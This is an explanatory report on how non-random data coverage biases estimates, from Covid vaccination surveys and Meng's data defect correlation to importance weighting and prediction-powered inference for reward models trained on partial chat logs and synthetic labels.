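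To separate the effect of recruitment from that of weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted the Axios–Ipsos responses from one March wave using only age group and gender, roughly as Delphi–Facebook did. This increased the error by about a point, to 2 points. Delphi–Facebook's estimate was 11 points too high at the time. So the difference came mostly from who was in the sample, and better weights could have removed only part of it.

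Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys the researchers checked also missed the official count. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59, and half were off by 9.8 points or more. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the international version of the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average in India, compared with 14 for a survey by the polling firm CVoter, although the Facebook survey had about nine times as many responses.

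### Two meanings of effective sample size

Based on the weights alone, Delphi–Facebook's 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to roughly 170,000 equally weighted ones. Bradley and colleagues also calculated an effective sample size that accounts for bias, which is the size of a simple random sample that would typically be as far from the truth. By that measure, the survey was equivalent to a random sample of fewer than 10 people in April 2021.

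The second figure sounds absurd, but the arithmetic is short. For a yes-or-no question with an even split, the standard deviation σ of the answers is 0.5, and a random sample of size n has a typical error of σ/√n. Setting this equal to an error of 0.17 gives

n = (0.5 / 0.17)² ≈ 9

The 360 in the lawyer example reflects only the precision lost through weighting, so a developer should not treat it as a measure of overall accuracy. If the weighted estimate is 10 points from the truth because the lawyers who stayed differ from those who left in ways the weights don't correct, the 1,000 records give an estimate about as accurate as one from 25 randomly chosen users.

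Ordinary margins of error do not show the problem. The 95% confidence intervals from Axios–Ipsos contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while those from the Census Bureau's much larger survey missed it in almost every wave.

### The data defect correlation

The analysis of the vaccine surveys rests on a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard who also worked on the vaccine study, split the error of any sample average into three factors:

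error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the number of people in the population and n is the number in the data. The middle factor shrinks as the data covers more of the population, and reaches zero when nobody is missing. The last factor, σ, measures how much people's answers vary; if everybody gave the same answer, data from one person would be enough.

The first factor, ρ, is the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the population, between people's answers and whether they are in the data (1 if they are, 0 if they are not). A positive ρ means that people whose answers have higher values are more likely to be in the data. In a simple random sample, ρ is close to zero because selection does not depend on people's answers.

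The formula is an exact identity, so it also applies to the invented example at the start of the report, in which logs covering 60% of users showed a 70% preference for answer A when the true figure was 58%. In that example, σ is 0.49 and the middle factor is 0.82, so ρ must be about 0.30. The logs estimate the preference only as accurately as a random sample of about 17 people would, however many users the chatbot has.

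A much smaller correlation can also ruin an estimate when the data covers a small part of the population. Meng estimated from a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between planning to vote for Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. He then imagined 2.3 million responses, or 1% of eligible voters, with the same defect. With voters evenly split, the error is

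0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 percentage points

That is the typical error of a random sample of 400. The correlation is small, but larger than in a random sample from 230 million people, where it would typically be below 0.0001.

Wide coverage still helps. Meng compared a dataset covering 80% of a population with a random survey of 1% that had a 60% response rate. The large dataset is more accurate unless its data defect correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If it covers only half the population, the limit falls to about 13 times. This is encouraging for developers whose consumer logs include most users, since some people would also refuse to answer a survey.

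Weighting changes two of the factors. It can reduce the correlation between being in the data and the answer, which is its purpose, but uneven weights enlarge the middle factor:

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and ρ_w is the correlation after weighting. In the lawyer example f is 10%, and the weights raise the middle factor from 3.0 to 5.2, so they reduce the error only if they reduce the correlation by more than about 42%.

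Meng warns that weights based on a low probability are very sensitive to mistakes in estimating it. Suppose the developer has to guess how many lawyers use the chatbot and puts their consent rate at 1% instead of 2%. Each lawyer's data then counts twice as much as it should, relative to a hobbyist's, and the estimate falls from 60% to 53%. Capping large weights limits the effect of such mistakes but leaves some of the original bias.

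Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has the same value, 1, for inclusion. The calculation requires an outside figure, such as an election result, the CDC's count or a gold sample. Meng suggests that past values of ρ might give a rough idea of future ones if people's response habits persist. A developer that has measured the gap between consenting and missing users could use that figure to judge later logs, at least until it changes its consent settings.

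### The survey designers' reply

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) disputed an early draft of the vaccine study. They agreed that their Delphi–Facebook survey overestimated vaccination but said that they had designed it to track changes and compare places. A steady bias does little harm to such comparisons.

They have a good point about comparisons. On 27 March 2021, when the survey was near its worst at ranking states by vaccination rate, a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to do as well. By the summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000. These sample sizes are far smaller than 250,000 but far larger than 10. The final version of the vaccine study also reports that the survey was ranking states much more accurately by May.

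The evidence on changes over time is less favourable to them. Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the error can grow even if nobody's willingness to respond changes. In their example, half the population is half as likely as the other half to get vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer. When 15% of everyone is vaccinated, the survey estimate is 18%, and when 60% is, the estimate is 72%. This explains the growing error without any decline in the survey's methods, but it also means the survey overstates the increase in vaccination. Bradley and colleagues found that both large surveys did so.

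Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected that ρ, when researchers calculate it from a survey's total error, includes errors in people's answers as well as in who was selected. If an intimidating interviewer made everyone in a perfect random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculated ρ would be large even though the selection was faultless. Axios–Ipsos had asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with themselves as one option, and that wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Bradley and colleagues accept that their figure includes such errors, so researchers can't use it to work out exactly how much of the 17 points came from selection.

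A chatbot developer may need an accurate trend or an accurate percentage. It can tolerate a stable bias if it only wants to notice that questions about rotas are becoming more common. But a reward model learns the size of a preference, so an error in the percentage carries over into its scores.

### From surveys to chat logs

The vaccine results come from surveys, and the bias in chat logs could be smaller or larger than 17 points. People choose to answer a survey, while a consumer whose chats a developer trains on may never have opened the settings page. Leaving a default alone may therefore be less closely related to a person's tastes than answering a Covid survey is to vaccination. Employers also remove whole workforces from the logs, regardless of what individual employees want. There is no official count of preferred answers to measure this bias against.

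Meng's formula still applies to user conversations because it holds for data from any source. The vaccine surveys also show that weighting by the obvious characteristics can leave a large error. A developer that weights by country and subscription plan uses less information about its users than the Census Bureau used about its respondents.

The developer could also weight its logs to match a figure it knows for all users. Since June 2021, one American survey panel has weighted its Covid surveys so that their vaccination rate matches the CDC's. The developer might match the average number of messages per session, if its privacy terms let it count them. This would be useful mainly if session length is related to the preferences it wants to estimate.

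### Weights in neural networks

So far the weights have corrected an average. For neural network training, *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights can lose their effect when the network is large enough to fit every example in its training data.

In one experiment, they trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and passed through the data 1,000 times. Early in training, weighting dogs heavily made the network label more test images as dogs. This effect faded as training went on, and for most weights the result eventually became indistinguishable from that of unweighted training. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise whether two sentences meant the same thing.

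While the network still gets many examples wrong, it has to trade some mistakes against others, and the importance weights determine which mistakes matter more. Once it fits every example, each loss is so close to zero that multiplying it by five makes little difference. Further training mostly widens the gap between the two classes. In simple linear networks, the final boundary depends only on the positions of the examples closest to it, so giving those examples more weight does not move it.

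L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton were uneasy that a weight's influence depends on a training setting that has nothing to do with who is missing from the data.

These classifiers were small by current standards, and the weights applied to classes of images or sentence pairs, not to groups of people. Later theory supports the main result, though. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained mathematically why the effect fades once a network can separate its training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that when training stops after a limited number of steps,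 the benefit depends on how the weights change the margin (the gap the model leaves between classes) and on how closely the weighted training data resembles the target population.

Weights should therefore matter more for a reward model that sees each label once or twice than for one that trains until it has memorised the labels. In the second case, weights can lose their effect even when users disagree. If only one person judges each comparison, as with most of OpenAI's comparisons for InstructGPT, a large model can memorise a lawyer's choice on one prompt and a hobbyist's opposite choice on another without trading one off against the other.

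A developer can check this by keeping some of the lawyers' labels out of training and testing whether a weighted reward model predicts them better than an unweighted one. If it doesn't, the weights may have lost their effect, or the two groups may have similar preferences. The test covers only lawyers who consented, so it can't detect whether they differ from those who didn't.

### Weighting preference labels by group

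Recent work on language models often deals with the same imbalance in other ways. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* comes closest to weighting by group. It filters and weights each country's ratings using scores from a general reward model, which improved overall test performance while avoiding alignment to skewed preferences. A correction for consent would instead base the weights on how many of a country's users are missing.

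The basis for the weights can matter a lot. The same paper describes Mallows-DPO, which gives more weight to examples on which people strongly agree. That may reduce noise, but it could also reduce the influence of prompts on which lawyers and hobbyists differ.

*PAFO* (2026) addresses the finding that reward models predict the choices of people with minority preferences less accurately, partly because those people supply few labels. It fine-tunes a separate reward model for each preference group, then trains a single model to reproduce the separate models' outputs. The single model does not require a user's group as input, so it suits a chatbot that does not ask users their profession.

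*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that applies later, when the chatbot itself is learning from reward scores. The method compares each answer's reward with the typical rewards for its preference group, instead of giving some examples more weight. Suppose answers for hobbyists usually score 8 and answers for lawyers usually score 4 (these scores are invented). An answer for a lawyer that scores 6 is unusually good, but it would look poor next to the hobbyists' answers.

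All three methods need labels from the group in question. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that complete overlap, where every kind of user has judged every possible text, is unrealistic for language because there are far too many texts. A reward model can still generalise to combinations of users and texts missing from the data if people's choices depend on a smaller number of underlying features, such as caution or length, that recur across texts.

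In the lawyer example, this would let a developer predict how consenting lawyers would judge a contract that none of them had seen, but it would not show how much the other lawyers value caution. To learn that, the developer would need some preferences from those other lawyers. It could then weight the rest of its data so that the data predicts those preferences.

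## Arena: combining human and synthetic preferences with learned weights

To weight by known population shares, a developer must decide in advance which characteristics matter, such as profession or country. A developer with a few thousand preference labels from the people it wants to serve can instead use those labels to set the weights. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) do this for reward models in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, giving more weight to training examples that make the model better at predicting the labels in a small target set, no matter who supplied the examples. If the target labels come from lawyers, for example, labels from hobbyists who judge contracts the way lawyers do also gain weight.

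### Adjusting the weight of every label

The method alternates between training the reward model and changing the weights:

1. Every preference label starts with a weight of 1. The reward model trains on the weighted labels for part of a full run, typically a tenth.
2. The researchers measure the model's average loss on the target set.
3. For each training label, they calculate how the target loss would have changed if that label had counted slightly more. This figure is the label's metagradient, and calculating it means working back through every training step since the last update.
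4. Labels that increased the target loss lose weight, and labels that reduced it gain weight.
5. Training continues with the new weights. After each full run, the reward model starts again from scratch but the weights carry over.

If g is a label's metagradient and η sets the size of the step, the basic update is

new weight = max(0, old weight − η × g)

As a made-up example, suppose g is −0.02 for a lawyer's vote, which means that giving the vote more weight would lower the target loss. If η is 5, the vote's weight rises from 1 to 1.1.

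Some earlier methods evaluated an example by its effect after only one training step. Driss and colleagues found that updating the weights at every step made the results much worse. Their reward models are trained on each example only once per run, which should largely avoid the problem Byrd and Lipton found, where weights lose their effect once a network has memorised its examples.

### A rule that carries over to larger models

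Learning the weights takes a lot of compute. With about 77,000 votes and a language model of only half a billion parameters, the method took 58 GPU-hours to reach a test loss of 0.635. Learning a separate weight for every label also provides no weights for labels that arrive later.

The researchers therefore also trained a rule that calculates a weight from the text. An embedding model from OpenAI turns the prompt and each of the two answers into 1,536 numbers, or 4,608 in total. The rule multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds a constant b, and converts the result s into a positive weight:

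weight = ln(1 + e^s)

The rule has 4,609 adjustable parameters regardless of the number of labels, and it needs no information about the voter. In tests on about 45,000 votes, it worked about as well as separate weights.

Driss and colleagues learned the rule with the half-billion-parameter model, using 45,000 votes and 5,000 comparisons from the target subject. They then kept the rule fixed and used it to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each did better than a model of the same size trained without weights. The same was true when they applied the rule to about 3.5 times as many votes, most of which had not been used to learn it. A developer could therefore learn the rule with a small model and reuse it for larger ones, although the largest model tested was small by 2026 standards.

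### Tests on Arena's votes

The training data came from Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena voting site. The researchers tried to adapt the data to two targets, each with a test set that they did not use to learn the weights.

| Data | Comparisons | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Arena votes | 155,577 | Visitors to the site |
| Synthetic labels | 155,577 | Gemini 3 Flash, on the same pairs of answers |
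| Flagged votes | 10,000 | Suspected bots and hostile users |
| Expert | 3,000 target, 547 test | Arena visitors, on sophisticated specialist prompts |
| STEM | 6,796 target, 6,796 test | Qualified paid annotators, or a check of the mathematics |

A model trained on all the Arena votes without weights had a loss of 0.6631 on the STEM test set. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.5572. A model that gave both answers equal scores would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the preferred answers rose from 51.5% without weights to 57.3% with them.

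In a separate comparison, the method reached a loss of 0.578. The best alternative, TRAK, which scores each example's contribution and discards the least useful ones, reached 0.619. Discarding too many examples can distort the preferences in the data. The shorter answer won 40% of the full set of Arena votes, but 81% of the tenth that another selection method, TracIn, scored highest. When TracIn kept only that tenth, the test loss rose to 1.739. The researchers did not establish that the skew toward shorter answers caused the higher loss.

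A developer could also train on its gold sample instead of using it to learn weights. Driss and colleagues compared the two uses by adding STEM comparisons to a base of about 33,000 Arena votes. At every budget they tried, setting aside 250 of the STEM comparisons to learn the weights and training on the rest worked best. A developer with few labels from its missing users can therefore use a small share of them to weight the rest of its data.

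The STEM test is weaker evidence about people's tastes. Some of its labels depend on mathematical correctness, so the learned weights may mostly have favoured votes for correct answers. A hospital administrator who prefers short answers differs from other users in taste. The Expert target is closer to her case because it contains users' own votes, and learned weights lowered the test loss there too. But those users came from the same website as the training data.

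The Expert experiments also showed overfitting. With all the Arena votes, the first few updates improved the test loss, but later ones improved only the loss on the target set. There were about 52 separate weights for every target comparison, enough to fit the quirks of those 3,000 votes.

### Adding Gemini's labels

To test synthetic labels, the researchers trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, on 110,000 labels from Gemini, and on both together, then measured each model's loss on the Expert test set. Gemini produced each label by predicting which of two answers to a prompt would better satisfy the user. Its predictions matched the human choice in 68% of all the Arena votes.

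Without weights, the model trained on the 45,000 human votes alone did best, followed by the one trained on a mixture of human votes and Gemini's labels, then the one trained on Gemini's labels alone. With learned weights, the mixture did best, and the model trained on Gemini's labels came much closer to the one trained on human votes. In a similar test with flagged votes, the weights of suspected bots fell during training, which undid the damage from those votes in almost every mixture.

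Mixing in synthetic labels is therefore justified only if there is a way to tell the helpful ones from the harmful ones. Here the 3,000 human votes in the Expert target provided it, so even the "synthetic" reward model relied on human judgments when it used weights. The Gemini labels were also for real requests from Arena's visitors, so Gemini replaced the voters but not the people who wrote the prompts. A developer without users has neither the voters nor the prompt writers.

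Weights also can't turn a wrong label into a right one, because they never fall below zero. If every label in the data favours long answers to questions about rotas, the method can give those labels less weight, but it has no labels favouring short answers to give more weight to. It might still learn to prefer short answers from other kinds of prompt. The paper's theoretical results have a similar condition. In one, a synthetic labeller makes a small, systematic error on half the examples. Selecting examples with the help of a target set eventually removes the effect of that error, while training on everything and then fine-tuning on the target set does not. But the proof assumes that half the labels are correct and that the search finds the best possible selection.

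In another experiment, Driss and colleagues used a ranking as the target instead of individual preference labels. They chose weights to make the reward model's ranking of chatbots match the ranking from human votes. Over nine tests on chatbots left out of training, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 without weights to 0.95 with them. A hospital might be more willing to report how its staff ranked several chatbots than to share each person's choices. However, a ranking contains less information than the individual choices, and nobody in this experiment had withheld their data.

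### The authors' interest in the result

Four of the seven authors are affiliated with Arena, which supplied the votes. The other three work for Hiddenweights, including Andrew Ilyas, its co-founder and chief scientist. Hiddenweights is already working with early customers and wants to automate the design of AI training, so learned weights are close to what it hopes to sell.

The paper has safeguards, such as separate test sets and matched random seeds for weighted and unweighted models, and most of the data is public. But it dates from October 2026, so other groups have had little time to repeat the experiments. According to the paper, earlier research on reweighting had mixed results. So far, the finding about human and synthetic labels is based on a test set of 547 comparisons and comes from people with a stake in the method.

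### Subtracting the error of synthetic labels

Learned weights produce a reward model, but a developer may first want to know what share of a missing group prefers one kind of answer to another. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to estimate this from many synthetic labels and a few human ones. (Anastasios Angelopoulos and Tijana Zrnic worked on both this paper and the Arena study.) The method measures the synthetic labels' average error on a gold sample and subtracts it:

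corrected estimate = synthetic average for the whole group − (synthetic average − human average in the gold sample)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a language model predicts the choices of 10,000 members of a group and estimates that 55% prefer answer A to answer B. The developer also asks 200 real members, the gold sample. The model predicts that 56% of them prefer A, but only 42% do. The model's estimate for the gold sample is 14 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the group is 55 − 14 = 41%. A's Bradley-Terry score moves from 0.20 above B's to 0.36 below it, so the correction changes which answer a reward model should favour.

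The model can have any amount of bias, as long as its errors in the gold sample are typical of its errors in the whole group. This is a big advantage over the simulated respondents described earlier, whose averages a developer would have to trust.

The same correction can apply to a training loss. The developer calculates the loss on the synthetic labels, then adds the gold sample's average difference between the loss with human labels and the loss with synthetic ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the general approach on simpler quantities such as averages and regression coefficients, so their results don't show how well it would work for a large reward model.

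### How many people the synthetic labels are worth

The corrected estimate has two sources of chance error:

standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of its predictions / N)

Here n is the number of people in the gold sample and N is the number of synthetic labels. Suppose the model and the person agree in 80% of cases. To be 14 points too high on average, the model must wrongly pick A in 17% of cases and wrongly pick B in 3%. The variance of these errors is 0.20 − 0.14² ≈ 0.180, so the standard error is

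√(0.180 / 200 + 0.2475 / 10,000) ≈ 3.0 percentage points

The 200 people alone would give an error of 3.5 points. Ten thousand synthetic labels therefore add about as much precision as 63 more people. A million synthetic labels would still leave the error at 3.0 points, because nearly all of the remaining error comes from having only 200 people.

If the model and the person agree less often, the correction can be less precise than ignoring the model altogether. In this example that happens below about 74% agreement, and Gemini agreed with Arena's voters only 68% of the time. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a number λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the model. A λ of 1 gives the original method and a λ of 0 uses only the people. The developer chooses the value that minimises the standard error. Applied to the same example, the options compare as follows:

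| Method | Standard error at 80% agreement | Standard error at 68% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people alone | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Original correction | 3.0 points | 3.9 points |
| Correction with the best λ | 2.7 points | 3.2 points |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found useful savings in the natural sciences. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. The saving was smaller for a question about income and private health insurance, which needed 5,569 labels with the method and 6,653 without it.

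Another group's test on survey answers was less encouraging. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) used four language models to predict answers to two American surveys, with questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, and treated 100 real respondents as the gold sample. The uncorrected estimates were wrong by an average of 35% to 86% of the true value, depending on how the synthetic answers were produced. Correction with a tuned λ reduced the error to 3% to 5%.

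Most of that accuracy came from the 100 people. With the tuned correction, the synthetic answers added the equivalent of one to seven more respondents on average, and 14 in the best case. Without tuning, adding the synthetic answers reduced accuracy to what 57 to 68 people would have given alone. Krsteski and colleagues also found that a developer with few human answers should use most of them for the correction rather than for fine-tuning the language model.

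So asking a few more people may be better than generating thousands of labels, especially when each person can answer quickly. Synthetic labels are more valuable when human judgments are slow and the model is fairly accurate, as with long reports. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) recommends assigning more human respondents to the questions where the model is weak. For a chatbot, these might be questions of tone or length on which users differ, but the developer can't be sure which questions they are before asking anyone.

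### Keeping the gold sample separate

If a developer used the same gold sample to learn the weights and to measure the resulting model's error, the model would look too accurate, because the weights already fit the choices of the people in that sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call this double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* and show that it produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

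The simplest solution is to split the sample. With 500 missing users, the developer could learn weights from 250 and use the other 250 to correct the model's predictions. To make fuller use of the data, the developer could instead divide the sample into several parts, train a model on all but one, use it to predict the choices in the part left out, and repeat this for each part. Every person's data then helps both to learn the weights and to correct the predictions, but no model predicts a choice it was trained on.

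The developer also needs cases for the 10,000 synthetic labels, and in the simplest version of the method these must come from the same population as the gold sample. If staff at a hospital judge answers to their own requests, the model has to predict choices on similar requests, which the developer may not be able to see. The developer can avoid this by having everyone judge the same public prompts, but the corrected estimate then describes the staff's preferences on those prompts, not on their own requests.

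### Who would join a gold sample

Neither the Arena study nor the survey test involved people who had withheld their data. Arena's visitors chose to vote on a public website, the STEM annotators did paid work, and the survey respondents belonged to established panels. Krsteski and colleagues drew their 100 people at random from those who had answered, so the gold sample should resemble that group. A developer can invite a random sample of its missing users, but some may decline, and those who accept may not resemble the rest.

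Suppose only 20% of the missing group in the earlier example would join, and the 42% figure describes only them. If 30% of the others prefer A, the true share for the group is about 32%. The corrected estimate of 41% is then 9 points too high, though still much closer than the model's 55%. But if 60% of the others prefer A, the true share is about 56%, so the model's estimate was nearly right and the corrected one is 15 points too low. The standard error is 3.0 points in both cases because it measures only chance variation.

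Song and colleagues point out that every method they reviewed, including using only the human answers, gives biased results when people's answers affect whether they take part. They also say the requirement that the gold sample represent the whole group is largely untestable.

*Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) applies the distinction between "missing at random" and "missing not at random" to patients left out of medical studies. The same distinction applies to people left out of a gold sample. If night-shift nurses rarely have time to join, the developer can give more weight to the model's errors on those who do. This reweighting can't correct for the absence of nurses who decline because they find chatbots long-winded.

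Why people are missing from the data should affect how good a sample the developer can get. An employee who is missing because her company signed a contract never refused to take part herself. If the company agrees to a test and lets a random selection of staff take part during working hours, most of them may accept, including those who dislike the product. The main bias then comes from which companies agree. A law firm with very sensitive clients will probably decline, and its staff may want more caution than those at a firm that accepts.

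Consumers who opted out to protect their chats may be happy to judge answers to somebody else's prompts, but those who opted out because they don't want to help the company build AI will probably refuse again. Payment will attract some people more than others, as OpenAI's free tokens probably do. People who use chatbots constantly are also more likely to see an invitation inside the product and to care about the result.

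*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that labelled data may leave out the groups for whom unfair treatment matters most. For a chatbot, these groups might include people with an illness or an insecure immigration status, who have strong reasons to avoid having their conversations studied.

A biased gold sample does more damage than its size suggests when the weights are learned from it. If 3,000 volunteers like long, detailed answers, the method will give more weight to those of the 155,577 votes that favor such answers. A test set from the same volunteers would then show an improvement, even if the users who declined to volunteer found the new model worse.

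A developer could get some idea of this bias by randomly varying the payment it offers. Suppose it invites 2,000 missing users to judge the same pairs of answers, offering half of them $10 and the other half $50, and that 10% accept the lower payment and 30% the higher one. Those who accept $10 prefer A 42% of the time, and those who accept $50 prefer it 34% of the time. If everyone who would join for $10 would also join for $50, the people who needed the larger payment must prefer A only about 30% of the time. The 70% who refused $50 could still be different, but the developer would know that willingness to take part is related to preference and that its estimate of 41% is probably too high.
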